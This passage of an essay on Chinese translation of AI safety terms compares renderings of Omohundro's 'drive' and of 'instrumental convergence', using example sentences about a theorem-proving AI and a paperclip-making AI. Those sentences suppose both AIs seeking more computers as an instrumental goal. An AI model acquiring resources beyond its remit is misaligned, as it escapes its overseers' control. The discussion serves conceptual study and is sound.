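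Chinese Wikipedia translates Omohundro's "drive" as 驱力 (qūlì, "driving force"), which is also the term used in psychology. The article warns that the two senses differ and illustrates this with the tax return example, which Bostrom used to object to the word "drive". Its definition adds that such tendencies will "inevitably" (无可避免地, wú kě bìmiǎn de) appear unless designers take care to prevent them at the outset, which is more emphatic than Omohundro's own wording. The article also translates the acquisition of resources as 资源渴求 (zīyuán kěqiú), a craving for resources. The character 渴 means "thirsty", so the phrase suggests the psychological sense that the article warns against. 获取资源 (huòqǔ zīyuán, "acquiring resources") would avoid this.

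### The same sentence with each word

The difference between 趋同 and 收敛 is easier to judge in a full sentence. Here is one about the two machines with 趋同:

> 证明定理的人工智能和制造回形针的人工智能最终目标不同，但它们的工具性目标很可能趋同：两者都有理由获取更多计算机。

A back-translation is: "The AI that proves theorems and the AI that makes paperclips have different final goals, but their instrumental goals will very likely tend towards the same: both have reason to acquire more computers." With 收敛, the sentence becomes:

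> 证明定理的人工智能和制造回形针的人工智能最终目标不同，但它们的工具性目标很可能收敛：两者都有理由获取更多计算机。

This means "The theorem-proving AI and the paperclip-making AI have different final goals, but their instrumental goals will very likely settle down (or become more restrained); both have reason to acquire more computers."

The two sentences do equally well on three of the five points in the test because of the words around the verb. The contrast between 工具性目标 ("instrumental goals") and 最终目标 ("final goals") shows that the shared goals are means. These goals are also the subject of the verb, so neither sentence implies that the machines themselves become alike. Finally, 很可能 ("very likely") keeps the claim from sounding like a law.

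The 趋同 sentence shows more clearly that the two machines arrive at the same goals independently. 趋同 includes the word "same", so it means that their goals become alike, and the opening clause makes clear that they started with different final goals. With 收敛, each machine's goals could settle on something different, and only the remark about computers corrects this. 收敛 also conveys the point about instinct and emotion less well, because in everyday speech it implies self-control. Read that way, the sentence contradicts itself, since more restrained goals would hardly be a reason to acquire more computers.

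Saying what something converges to solves most of this. 收敛到同一个工具性目标 (shōuliǎn dào tóng yí gè gōngjùxìng mùbiāo) means "converge to the same instrumental goal" and is natural technical Chinese. 趋同 needs no such addition, but 工具性趋同 would still be clearer with the noun 目标 ("goal"). 工具性目标趋同 (gōngjùxìng mùbiāo qūtóng, "instrumental goals tending towards the same") is only two characters longer, and a reader could no longer take it to be about tools.
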